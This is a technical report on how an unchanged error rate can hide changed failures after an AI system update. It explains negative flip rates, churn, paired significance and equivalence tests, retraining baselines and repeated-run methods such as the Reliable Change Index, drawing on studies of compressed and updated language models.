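# Detecting Shifts in the Composition of Failures After an AI System Update

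## How an unchanged error rate can hide changed failures

Developers often change AI systems that people already use. They replace the model weights, compress the model to run on cheaper hardware, reword the prompt, or add to the documents the system searches. In this report, "update" means any such change. Before releasing an update, the developer usually runs a set of test cases through the new version and compares its error rate, the share of cases it gets wrong, with the old version's. If the rate has not risen, the developer takes that as reassurance.

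An error rate is the number of failures divided by the total number of cases, so it doesn't show which cases failed. Suppose a new version handles a hundred cases that the old one failed on, but fails on a hundred others that the old one handled. The error rate is unchanged, so comparing the two rates would not reveal that anyone who depended on the system for one of the newly failing cases is worse off.

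A failure here is an output or action that counts as wrong or harmful under a rule fixed before the comparison. If a team changes its scoring rule along with its model, it cannot tell which change moved the score. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) kept the language model the same and changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from its text. Reported accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

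The composition of a system's failures is how they are spread across cases, failure types and groups of people, as distinct from how many there are.

### What can shift

Most simply, the new version can fail on as many cases as the old one, but on different ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives examples of new failures from the update of the open model Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version answered "blue whale", which the test counts as correct, and the new one answered "howler monkey". Another question asked for the weekly income of a teacher who has five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, with 15 students in each class paying $15 each. The old version correctly answered $7,425, while the new one answered $2,925, which is the income from one weekday plus Saturday.

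Failures can also change in type. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared successive OpenAI models on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise constraints on its reply. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that ignores differences in surface formatting. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the strict score fell by 3.9 percentage points, while the loose score fell by 0.04, leaving the error rate under the loose rule flat at about 30%. The gap between the two scores, which reflects failures of format alone, grew from 5.1 to 9.0 points. This is a new problem for customers whose software parses the replies, though customers whose staff read them may notice nothing.

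An update can also change which people bear the failures. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two updates of small open models on 2,000 exam questions in four subjects. Both updates raised overall accuracy, by 1.6 points for Llama and 2.8 for Qwen. But the new Llama was less accurate in physics and more accurate in economics, law and psychology, while the new Qwen was less accurate in law and more accurate in the other three. The study compared subjects rather than people, but with either update, a physics student and a law student would have seen accuracy move in opposite directions. The Llama result is firmer, because the total number of Qwen questions that got worse was within the range that randomly relabelling the versions could produce.

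These shifts overlap but are distinct. On a fixed set of test cases, failures cannot move from one group of people to another unless different cases fail. The type of failure, however, can change even when the same cases fail. For example, a model that used to invent an answer to a question may now decline to answer it.

### The two-by-two table

Run both versions on the same *n* cases and sort each case by its two outcomes. Four cells result:

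| | New version correct | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version correct** | both correct (*a*) | negative flip (*b*) |
| **Old version wrong** | positive flip (*c*) | both wrong (*d*) |

The flip terms come from work on image classifiers by Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*. A negative flip is a case the old version handled correctly and the new version gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The old version's failures are the bottom row and the new version's are the right-hand column, so:

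old error rate = (*c* + *d*) / *n*

new error rate = (*b* + *d*) / *n*

new error rate − old error rate = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

The change in the number of errors equals the number of negative flips (cases only the new version gets wrong) minus the number of positive flips (cases only the old version gets wrong), because the cases both versions get wrong cancel. If the error rate is unchanged, there are as many negative flips as positive ones, but there could be few or many of each.

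The negative flip rate is *b*/*n*, negative flips as a share of all test cases. Some studies, including Sheng and Lu's, divide by the number of cases the old version got right instead, which gives a larger figure for the same update. Churn is (*b* + *c*)/*n*, the share of cases whose outcome changed in either direction. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) uses counts, so the net change is the difference between the two kinds of flip and churn is their sum. If a developer publishes both churn and the change in accuracy, readers can calculate the share of cases that flipped in each direction.

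When both versions have the same error rate *e*, the negative flip rate can be anywhere from 0 to the smaller of *e* and 1 − *e*. It is 0 if exactly the same cases fail. It cannot exceed *e*, because every negative flip is a failure of the new version, and it cannot exceed 1 − *e*, because every negative flip is a case the old version got right. For a system that is right more than half the time, the maximum is therefore the error rate. For a system that fails on 80% of a hard benchmark, the maximum is 20%, because the old version got only 20% of the cases right.

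Take 10,000 cases, with 1,000 failures in each version:

| How the failures overlap | Both wrong | Negative flips | Positive flips | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same cases fail | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 100 | 900 | 900 | 18% |
| No failing case in common | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |

Every row has an error rate of 10% before and after the update. Independence means that the old version's result on a case doesn't help predict the new version's. The new version then fails on 10% of the 9,000 cases the old one got right (900) and 10% of the 1,000 it got wrong (100). Unrelated failures are therefore enough to produce nine tenths of the greatest possible turnover.

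### How much turnover real updates bring

Two versions of a system usually share more failures than they would if their failures were independent, but not all of them, because a case that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the other. Yan and colleagues trained the same small image classifier twice on the same photographs. The error rates were 30.24% and 30.29%, and the negative flip rate was 6.44%. Independent failures would have produced a negative flip rate of 0.6976 × 0.3029, or about 21%, so the actual rate was about 30% of that. By the identity above, the positive flip rate was 6.39%. Nearly 13% of the photographs therefore changed outcome, while the error rate changed by only 0.05 percentage points.

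The same researchers then trained a second replacement with a method that pulls the new network's outputs towards the old one's, most strongly where the old one was right. This replacement had an error rate of 30.47% and a negative flip rate of 2.35%. The two replacements have nearly the same error rate, but the first gets almost three times as many previously correct cases wrong.

The most direct evidence on exactly equal scores comes from compressed language models. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between a model and its compressed version from public item-by-item results. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them, but in 128 of those the compressed model got different items right. In the most extreme case, on a test of 198 items, 17.17% of the answers went from right to wrong and 17.17% from wrong to right, so about a third of the outcomes changed. Singh cautions that equal counts arise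 more easily by chance on such a short test, and the median churn among the 145 comparisons was much lower, at 7.2%.

Better compression does not remove the problem. In Singh's results, median churn was 13.7% for the older, community-made compressions and 4.8% for the newer, vendor-made ones, but in both sets it was about five times the median net change in accuracy.

Rewording a prompt can also change which answers are wrong while barely changing the error rate. In one of Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, an automatically revised prompt for classifying legal statements corrected 8 wrong answers but made 9 correct ones wrong, a net loss of one on a 49-question test. They took only one answer per question from each prompt, and a language model may answer the same question differently on a second try, so some of the 17 changes may be random variation.

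Two studies were designed to remove that noise. *Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) examines a system that looks up documents before answering, where the only update was a larger document index. It measured how often answers differed between the two indexes and subtracted how often they differed between repeated runs on the same index. On 400 questions, the excess was 10.25 percentage points when answers were compared by meaning, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. Not all of those changes are flips between right and wrong. When one wrong answer replaces another, the question stays in the "both wrong" cell, so counts of right and wrong answers don't show the change.

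Xu and Wu instead put each of 900 questions to each model 50 times and counted only changes that were too large and too consistent to be due to chance. They compared three pairs of OpenAI models on three benchmarks, and all nine comparisons showed both reliable gains and reliable losses. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, for instance, the average IFBench score rose by 1.9 points, but performance was reliably better on 11.3% of the prompts and reliably worse on 8.3%. Xu and Wu chose these benchmarks because the models still had room to change on them, so these shares would probably be lower on an easier test.

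### When a shift matters and when it does not

An update can change how much harm a system's failures do without changing its error rate, because failures often differ in severity. For example, a transcription system may stop misspelling street names and start dropping the word "not" from medical notes, yet keep the same error rate. If a failure on case *i* causes harm *w<sub>i</sub>*, the total harm is the sum of *w<sub>i</sub>* over the failing cases. An unchanged number of failures guarantees an unchanged total only if *w<sub>i</sub>* is the same for every case.

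Negative flips do more harm than positive flips do good because people rely on the system. Once they learn where they can trust it, they stop checking and miss new failures there. A new success in an area they distrust doesn't help them until they notice it. Yan and colleagues give the example of photo software that starts mislabelling old photographs it used to label correctly, which feels like a step backward even if the software has improved on average. Programs also depend on old behaviour. Software engineers call it a regression when an update breaks something that worked before. Yan and colleagues say companies seldom replaced image classifiers, despite steady published progress, because doing so risked breaking downstream processing.

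An unchanged error rate can also hide a change in who is affected by failures. A fall in failures among a large group can exactly offset a rise among a small one, and members of the small group don't benefit from the large group's improvement.

Not every shift is harmful. A researcher who labels a million photographs once, with no earlier labels to match, could use either of Yan and colleagues' twin networks without being affected by the 6.44%. Some shifts are improvements. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two OpenAI models on a set of factual questions. The older model answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. If declining to answer counts as a failure, the failure rate rose from 76% to 78%, even though wrong answers fell by about two thirds.

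Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is a similar case, with steadier overall accuracy. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reports that the model's accuracy on a knowledge test was 53%, comparable to its predecessor's, while its hallucination rate dropped from 88% to 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper behind the test, defines that rate as how often the model guesses wrong when it does not know the answer. If each version missed 47 questions in a hundred, false answers would have fallen from about 41 to about 24.

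Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad each kind of failure is. OpenAI says that "errors are worse than abstentions", which seems right for anyone who will act on the answer. Someone who checks every answer and wants a guess to start from might prefer the older behaviour.

### Which data the investigator has

The choice of method depends mostly on what the investigator was able to record. Ideally, the investigator has run both versions on the same cases. This fills in all four cells of the table for those cases and allows a statistical test on the flips. It requires access to the old version, or at least its saved outputs, and companies that sell access to language models retire them on published schedules. It also requires that the cases are the same. Singh found leaderboard entries in which the original and the compressed model had been scored on entirely different items, which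 readers could not have known from the two scores.

Once a system is in use, each request normally goes to only one version. The investigator then has two separate samples and can calculate an error rate for each, perhaps by failure type or group, but cannot fill in the table. If both versions fail on 10% of requests, the negative flip rate could be anywhere from 0 to 10%. The investigator can still compare failure types and groups if someone has recorded exposure, meaning who used each version and how much. Without that record, a change in the users can be mistaken for a change in the system. If a new version of a chatbot is released the week schools reopen, failures on homework questions may increase only because students are asking more of them.

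The worst case is having only voluntary reports of harm or malfunction from users, professionals or companies. These reports can't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures went unreported or how many times the system was used. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) sorted user-reported problems with open language models by type. Crashes made up 146 of 245 reports (59.6%) for the original Qwen, and reports for later versions shifted towards faulty output. That shift is equally consistent with the model crashing less often and with it crashing as often as before while more users complain about its answers.

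Many failures are never reported. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) compared real conversations with older OpenAI models against simulated ones with newer models. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% to under 10%, but in the vast majority of failures, the user still gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong.

Three older fields have worked with these kinds of data. In software regression testing, engineers keep a suite of tests that the program used to pass, rerun it after every change and investigate each test that now fails. These new failures are negative flips. The classical form assumes that the same input always gives the same result, which does not hold for language models, as Xu and Wu point out. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety data after a product goes on sale or into use. Makers and regulators of medical devices use complaints,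 follow-up studies and patient registries, and a registry can supply the exposure data that complaints lack. Drug safety monitoring relies heavily on voluntary reports, called spontaneous reports. Analysts look for disproportionality, which means that a type of event makes up a larger share of one drug's reports than of the comparison reports. They treat this pattern as a signal, which is a reason to investigate but does not establish a cause.

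## Running the old and new versions on the same test cases

When two versions run on the same cases, statisticians call the comparison a paired test, because each case gives a pair of results, one from each version.

### How to run a paired test

The developer settles on the test cases and the grading rule before seeing any of the new version's outputs. Xie, Lai and colleagues (2021), in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, suggest using either the labelled examples that developers already hold back from training or a hand-picked collection of critical uses. Held-back examples are better for estimating how often an update breaks things, because nobody chose them for their importance. A hand-picked collection can't support that estimate, but a single new failure in it may justify stopping a release.

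Both versions then answer every case under the same conditions, since small differences in conditions can produce flips unrelated to the update. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran an unchanged Llama model on two kinds of graphics chip, and 2.73% of the outcomes differed across 25,282 test items. The prompts must match too. Singh compared an item only if the original and compressed models received exactly the same full text.

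After grading both sets of answers by the same rule, the developer counts the negative flips (*b*) and the positive flips (*c*). To count flips, it is enough to grade the cases where the two outputs differ, because identical outputs get identical grades. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) describes running two classifiers on a billion unlabelled examples and using the disagreements as the test set. This shortcut suits systems that choose from a short list of labels, but it saves little grading with language models, because two models rarely write the same paragraph even when both are right.

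The last step is to read the negative flips, partly because some come from faults in the test setup. One compressed Llama model in Kübler and colleagues' experiments lost 39 percentage points of accuracy, and 53% of its outcomes flipped. When they ran some of the cases in different software, the loss was much smaller, which pointed to a bug in the program serving the model. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) read model outputs for *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* and found that a model specialised for programming might answer a question about US presidents and then carry on writing code. This made the answer hard to extract, so a grader would record lost knowledge when the model had only stopped following the answer format.

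### What carries over from software testing

The paired test is software regression testing applied to a learned model. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues observe in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) that software developers routinely find and fix regressions before a release, while machine learning developers rarely even measure them.

The analogy fails because a trained model has no complete specification. A programmer who writes a function to calculate sales tax knows what it must return for every purchase, and can trace a failed test to particular lines and repair them. Nobody has specified what an image classifier must do with every possible photograph. Its developer has labelled examples and a general aim of being right as often as possible, and training can serve that aim by getting some images wrong in order to get others right. Xie and colleagues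 add that unit tests, which check one small part of a program at a time, don't carry over because a neural network doesn't divide into functions that can be tested separately.

In ordinary software, one failed test can block a release until someone fixes the bug. But nearly every update to a learned model produces some negative flips, and retraining to repair one may cause others. So the developer has to decide how many to tolerate and which cases must never fail.

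### Negative flip rate and negative flip impact

The negative flip rate, *b*/*n*, can't exceed the new version's error rate, so an accurate system will have a low rate even if most of its remaining errors are new. Cai, Mansimov and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*, therefore also divide by the new error rate:

negative flip impact = negative flip rate / new error rate = *b* / (*b* + *d*)

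This is the share of the new version's errors that the old version would not have made.

The two measures can rank the same results differently. Cai and colleagues trained a grammar parser, a program that works out which word in a sentence depends on which, and then trained it again with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights. When scored on whole sentences, the second parser had a negative flip rate of 3.67% and a negative flip impact of 10%. When scored on single words, it had a lower rate, 1.55%, but a higher impact, 19%, because it got only about 8% of words wrong. The rate is the better guide to how many users will meet a newly broken case, while the impact is more useful to a support team that wants to know what share of its complaints will be new.

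Yan and colleagues introduced the negative flip rate. To compare systems with different error rates, they divide it by the rate expected if the old and new versions failed independently, and they call the result the relative negative flip rate.

### Why a lower error rate is neither sufficient nor necessary

The change in the error rate is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, where *b* is the number of negative flips (cases the new version breaks), *c* is the number of positive flips (cases it corrects), and *n* is the total number of cases. A developer can therefore lower the error rate by increasing positive flips without reducing negative ones, and a lower error rate rules out negative flips only if it is zero. In an example from Cai and colleagues, accuracy rises by one percentage point because the new model corrects 6% of cases and breaks 5%. Yan and colleagues found that replacing AlexNet, an early image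 classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still broke about 3% of cases.

A developer can reduce negative flips without lowering the error rate. Yan and colleagues upgraded a small classifier to a larger one in two ways. Ordinary training gave an error rate of 25.85% and a negative flip rate of 4.89%. Training that also pulled the new network's outputs towards the old one's gave a slightly higher error rate, 26.32%, but a negative flip rate of only 2.90%. Other methods reduce negative flips after training. Schumann and colleagues average the old and new weights, while Cai and colleagues use the old model to choose among the new one's candidate answers.

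### What the experiments found

Cormier and colleagues defined churn as the share of cases on which two classifiers disagree, and studied it because it made improvements hard to prove. Their classifiers had only two possible answers, so whenever they disagreed, exactly one was right. Suppose accuracy rises from 90% to 91%. If the new classifier keeps every correct answer and fixes 1% of cases, churn is 1%, and labelling ten of the disagreements is enough to show that it is better. If it breaks 9% of cases and fixes 10%, churn is 19%, and the developer must label almost a thousand disagreements.

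In tests on three public datasets with three learning algorithms, training each new classifier partly on the old one's predictions reduced churn, the share of cases on which the two disagree. Churn fell in all nine combinations, generally by about 20%. In one combination it fell by 30%, which raised from 42% to 87% the chance that labelling 100 disagreements would confirm the improvement.

Yan and colleagues studied negative flips, the cases that an old model gets right and its replacement gets wrong. They compared two copies of ResNet-152 that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were 78.3% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but their outcomes differed on 10.4% of the images. In another experiment, they replaced a classifier trained on 500 categories with one trained on those and 500 more. The negative flip rate on images from the original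 500 categories was 8.05%.

Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in language tasks. They adapted BERT, a then widely used language model, to tasks such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing. They then replaced it with a larger BERT, with other models, and with the same BERT trained from a different random seed. Across four tasks, every replacement broke at least 1.98% of cases. On the question-matching task, the larger BERT raised accuracy by 0.35 points but broke 2.82% of cases, about eight times the net gain. Cai and colleagues extended the work to systems that output a structure instead of a single label. In their worst case, 29% of the new model's errors were negative flips.

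In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) studied compressed language models, which developers want to behave exactly like the originals. The team compressed Llama 2 and Yi chat models with six methods and ran them on seven benchmarks. Accuracy changed by 0 to 2 points, but up to 13.6% of outcomes flipped. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, two of the methods flipped between 12% and 30% of outcomes.

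The two kinds of flip roughly balance, even though on a question with four options a correct answer that changes must become wrong, while a wrong answer that changes has only one correct option to land on. Dutta and colleagues attribute the balance to how much higher the model scores its chosen option than the runner-up. Compression adds small errors to the model's calculations, which reverse only close decisions, and wrong answers tend to be close decisions. One compression of the largest Llama 2 model changed 5.0% of its correct answers on a general knowledge exam and 13.2% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers that change also land on the correct option somewhat more often than random choice would predict. Together, these two effects roughly offset the disadvantage of having only one correct option.

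*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) studied full replacements of one language model by its successor. When Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on PIQA, a test of everyday physical tasks with two options per question, accuracy fell from 74.86% to 74.76%, but 11.59% of cases were negative flips. The table compares this update with earlier ones. The positive flips are calculated from the identity in the previous section, and all figures are percentages.

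| Update | Accuracy before and after | Negative flip rate | Positive flips | Negative flip impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to larger image classifier (Yan and colleagues) | 69.8 → 74.2 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 19 |
| BERT to larger BERT, question matching (Xie and colleagues) | 90.8 → 91.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 32 |
| Small to larger parser of spoken requests (Cai and colleagues) | 85.7 → 87.0 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 25 |
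| Llama 1 to Llama 2, PIQA (Echterhoff and colleagues) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 11.6 | 11.5 | 46 |

Guessing inflates the last row. Harmon and colleagues point out that two models guessing at random on two-option questions would produce 25% negative flips between them. To correct for this, they assume that a model which doesn't know an answer guesses evenly among the *k* options. There is then one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 wrong answers, and the negative flip rate due to luck alone is:

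old error rate / (*k* − 1) × new error rate

For the PIQA result this comes to 0.2514 × 0.2524, or about 6.3%, more than half of the 11.59%. The correction probably removes too much, because it also assumes the two versions guess independently, and related models may well guess alike. Still, flip rates from two-option tests deserve less weight than the same rates from open-answer tests.

Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where one wrong answer replaces another, since users may have learned to work around the old mistake. For written summaries, which have no single right answer, they count a negative flip whenever the summary's overlap with a human-written one falls. By that measure, Llama 2 did worse than Llama 1 on 49% of dialogues, even though its average score was slightly higher. But because even a tiny fall counts, two equally good models would score close to 50%. They also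 report the average size of the falls, which is more informative.

More recent work has found turnover at other stages of a model's development. Harmon and colleagues measured almost 30 combinations of models and further training. Losses were mostly low to moderate, but models trained to follow instructions lost more on questions about culture and general knowledge, while they gained in mathematics. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) follows a single model through training by trial and error. The researchers rechecked training questions that the model had previously answered correctly on every attempt, and in 269 of 1,275 checks (21%) it got some attempts wrong. In *The Illusion of Equivalency*, Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) track the share of cases that a model and its compressed version both get right, and they also find that behaviour changed even though accuracy was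 preserved.

### McNemar's test and its blind spot

The usual significance test for paired results comes from the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published it in 1947. It ignores the cases on which the versions agree and calculates:

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

If the two versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be negative as positive. The statistic then exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time, so a developer can treat a larger value as evidence that accuracy has changed.

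McNemar's test works well for that purpose. Kübler and colleagues calculate that treating the two scores as separate samples would overstate the uncertainty of their difference by a factor of about 2.2 for a typical compressed model with 50% accuracy and 10% churn. Using a one-sided version of the test, they show that a drop of 0.79 points in one compressed Llama model was very unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00002).

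But the test can't detect a change in composition. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases with 900 flips each way, the statistic is 0²/1,800, or zero, although 18% of the cases changed. An update with only 25 flips, 5 negative and 20 positive, gives a statistic of 15²/25, or 9, which is clearly significant. Adding more cases doesn't help if the flips still balance, because the statistic stays small.

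Applying the test to each benchmark separately helps a little, although it still misses flips that cancel out within a benchmark. For one 8-bit version of Llama, Kübler and colleagues found no significant drop when they pooled six benchmarks (*p* = 0.21), but the largest drop on a single benchmark was significant (*p* = 0.014) even after correcting for having picked the largest of six.

Developers also misuse the test by taking a non-significant result as proof that two versions are equally accurate, when they may simply have tested too few cases. Singh recommends an equivalence test instead. The developer declares in advance the largest accuracy difference *m* that would not matter, and then tests whether the true difference is smaller. To have an 80% chance of confirming equivalence between two equally accurate versions, with a 5% risk of confirming it wrongly, the number of cases required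 is about:

8.56 × churn / *m*²

With 18% churn and a margin of two points, an equivalence test needs about 3,900 cases. Singh's tables use a sample-size factor of 6.18, which gives only about a 60% chance of confirming equivalence, because the test must rule out a difference as large as the margin in both directions. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had declared a margin in advance. Declaring one would be better practice, but an equivalence test would still miss flips that cancel out. The update with 900 flips each way would pass easily on 10,000 cases.

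### Comparing churn with a retraining baseline

To detect a change in composition, the developer has to test churn itself. Some churn is inevitable, so a test for any churn at all would flag every update. Kübler and colleagues conclude that there is "no principled way to formulate a null hypothesis about flips", because even an unchanged model produces some flips when it runs on different hardware.

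A developer can measure baseline churn by retraining the old version on the same data with another random seed, running the retrained copy on the frozen cases, and counting how many outcomes differ from the original's. If the update's churn is well above that baseline, the update changed more outcomes than retraining alone would have. With 19 retrained copies, the developer can run a formal test. If the update were no different from another retraining, its churn would have a 5% chance of being the highest of the 20.

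Xie and colleagues' results on CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical, illustrate the comparison. Every row uses the same BERT model as the old version, and the positive flips and churn again follow from the identity.

| Replacement | Change in accuracy | Negative flips | Positive flips | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same BERT, new seed | +0.96 points | 3.4% | 4.3% | 7.7% |
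| Larger BERT | +2.59 points | 3.2% | 5.8% | 8.9% |
| ALBERT, a more compact design | −6.33 points | 10.7% | 4.4% | 15.2% |

ALBERT has about twice the baseline's churn, and it broke about three times as many cases as the new seed did. The larger BERT also has more churn than the baseline, but only because it fixed more cases. It broke about as many as the new seed did, since the difference of 0.2 points is two sentences in a test of roughly a thousand. An update that improves accuracy adds churn by fixing cases, so the developer should compare negative flips with the baseline as well as total churn.

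The baseline shows how much of the turnover comes from the new design, but it doesn't measure harm. Someone whose case has stopped working is harmed even if changing only the seed would have broken as many cases. The negative flips themselves matter more when deciding whether to release an update.

Few organisations could afford to train a large language model twice for this purpose, and outside customers can't retrain it at all. For compression, a cheaper equivalent is to compress the model again with a different sample of text, since many methods use a small sample to decide how to round the weights. Singh did this with two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight, changing the sample changed which method scored higher. Where even this is impossible, repeated runs of the unchanged version give a lower baseline, because they include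 random variation between runs but not the effect of retraining.

Kübler and colleagues' data include a baseline of this kind. Rerunning their unchanged Llama model, or moving it to different hardware or software, flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of outcomes. An 8-bit version flipped 7.5%, although its accuracy differed by only 0.02 points. Two other compressed versions had nearly equal flip rates, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the second had lost accuracy. Kübler and colleagues rightly conclude that flip counts are a poor guide to whether a model has become worse. However, the flips do show that the 8-bit version fails on different cases from the original, and the difference is well beyond what a change of hardware produced.

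Dutta and colleagues argue that flips also reveal damage that accuracy misses. In their experiments, GPT-4 judged compressed models with many flips to be noticeably worse in open-ended conversation. This is a correlation among models from 2023 on a test of 80 conversations, so a high flip rate is worth examining but isn't enough by itself to reject the update.

### What a frozen set of cases misses

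A paired test can find failures only on the cases in the set. If no case covers tenancy law, an update could ruin a chatbot's answers to tenants without causing a negative flip. Even a large set may contain few cases that a small change affects. Cormier and colleagues give the example of a change that alters 0.1% of outputs. In a set of 10,000 cases, about ten outputs would change, and nine of those would have to be improvements for the gain to be statistically significant.

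Trimming the test set to save money makes the gaps worse. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness added and found that 5,604 of 12,032 exam questions had the same outcome every time. They propose dropping these questions because their outcomes seldom flip. The smaller set kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by a heavily compressed version of the model. It detects a loss of accuracy efficiently, but it misses the other 356 flips, about one in seven, which were on questions the old model had always got right or always got wrong. Users may be least prepared for new failures on questions it had always got right.

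A fixed test set also becomes outdated as people ask about new events and products and developers add features. In one of Schumann and colleagues' examples, a voice assistant learns to order food, but the old test set contains no food orders. Adding food orders helps with later updates but can't produce negative flips for this update, because the old version never handled them. Repeated use also makes the set less reliable. Cormier and colleagues note that a developer who tries many candidate updates on the same cases will eventually find one that looks better by luck.

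Some labels may be wrong, which matters more for flips than for accuracy because there are fewer flips. If the old version gave the same wrong answer as the label and the new version gives the correct one, the test records a negative flip. With 3% negative flips and 1% of labels wrong, such mistakes could account for up to a third of the negative flips. Anyone who reads the negative flips has a good chance of noticing them. The opposite error, where only the new version has learned to reproduce a wrong label, is harder to catch because it counts as a positive flip, and developers have less reason to read those.

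## Separating real change from chance by repeated runs

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, because most systems choose each word partly at random. If each version of a system answers each question only once, some of the changes between right and wrong answers will come from this variation and not from the update. Drug trials face the same problem, since a patient's blood levels vary from day to day on an unchanged treatment.

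What an update changes is the pass probability, the chance that a version answers a given question correctly. Developers estimate it by running the question many times and taking the share of correct answers. Suppose the pass probability is *p*<sub>old</sub> before the update and *p*<sub>new</sub> after it, and each version answers once. Then:

chance of a negative flip = *p*<sub>old</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>new</sub>)

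If the update had no effect on the question, the pass probability *p* is the same before and after, and the chance of a negative flip is *p*(1 − *p*). This chance is highest when *p* is 0.5, where 25% of single-run comparisons show a negative flip and another 25% show a positive one, although nothing has changed. The chance of a negative flip is 9% when *p* is 0.9 and zero when *p* is 1.

A single run of each version can also miss a real change. If a question's pass probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the chance of seeing a negative flip is only 45%. The outcome stays the same 50% of the time, and the system appears to have improved on the question the other 5%.

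Over a large test, chance flips in the two directions roughly cancel, so the net change in accuracy is still about right. But they add to churn, which counts flips in both directions. A developer who wants to know which questions broke, or how many, needs to run each version of the system more than once.

### Noise at temperature zero

Developers can switch off the random choice of words by setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the highest-scoring word, a method called greedy decoding. Some noise remains because the scores depend slightly on rounding, which depends on what other requests the computer is processing at the same time. When two words have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the model picks and everything it writes afterwards.

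Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured this noise with a small open model and 3,380 questions from five benchmarks. Restarting the unchanged model flipped the outcome on 1.38% of questions, and sending the same requests in a different order flipped 1.72%. Storing the model's working memory at lower precision, a common way to save money, flipped 3.36%, about twice the rate from reordering. Compared with one run of the original, the lower-precision version corrected 63 wrong answers and got 61 previously correct ones wrong, so accuracy barely changed.

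One rerun was a poor baseline. Rane restarted the original model three times, and pairs of restarts differed on 25 to 62 questions. When Rane treated one restart as an update and used the other two as the baseline, the test wrongly reported a change. Rane therefore recommends at least three runs of the old version, including some with the requests in a different order. People who run the model on their own hardware can instead use software that makes each calculation independent of the other requests. With that software, the model ran about 4% slower, but restarts and reorderings produced identical text on every question. The low-precision memory still flipped 3.91% of outcomes.

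Separating real change from chance matters for the prompt revisions that Mitra and Mahmud studied at temperature zero. In five of their nine combinations of benchmark and model, churn was at least five times the net change. For example, on a general knowledge exam, the revised prompts corrected 31 of GPT-4o-mini's answers and broke 23, a net gain of eight from 54 changes. To measure the noise, they ran one unchanged prompt twice on 42 instruction-following questions, and one outcome changed. In the main experiment, an edited prompt changed ten outcomes on the same questions, although that experiment started from a different prompt.

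Most of those ten changes are therefore probably due to the edit. But with only one repetition on 42 questions, the true noise rate could still be as high as 13%. On a mathematics test, two runs of the same prompt solved 4 and 3 of 30 problems. Another model had a net loss of one problem on the same test after its prompt was revised, which is no larger than the difference between those two runs.

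### The Reliable Change Index

The psychologists Neil Jacobson and Paula Truax published the Reliable Change Index in 1991. Therapists use it to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than the questionnaire's own measurement error. Cacioli applied it to language models, with a test question in place of the patient. Each version answered each of the 2,000 exam questions ten times, at a temperature of 0.7. For each question:

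index = (new share correct − old share correct) / *S*<sub>diff</sub>

*S*<sub>diff</sub> = √(SEM<sub>old</sub>² + SEM<sub>new</sub>²)

SEM = SD × √(1 − *r*)

SEM is a version's standard error of measurement, SD is the standard deviation of its scores across the questions, and *r* is the reliability of those scores. To estimate reliability, Cacioli repeatedly split the ten answers into two random sets of five, checked how closely the two sets of scores agreed, and corrected for the smaller number of answers in each set. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If every question had the same normally distributed error, the index for an unchanged question would fall outside those limits about 5% of the time.

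By this rule, 21.3% of the questions changed reliably between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and 28.0% between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. Among these questions, the median change was five correct answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

Cacioli also compared the Llama verdicts with what a single greedy answer from each version would have shown. Of the 425 questions that had changed reliably, 179 (42%) showed no flip in the single answers. Of the 329 that did flip, 83 (25%) had not changed reliably. The 25% is a share of the flips, although Cacioli's summary describes it as a share of unchanged questions and Xu and Wu repeat that description. As a share of unchanged questions, it is about 5%. Some of the disagreement between the single and repeated answers may come from the temperature, which was zero for the single answers and 0.7 for the repeated ones.

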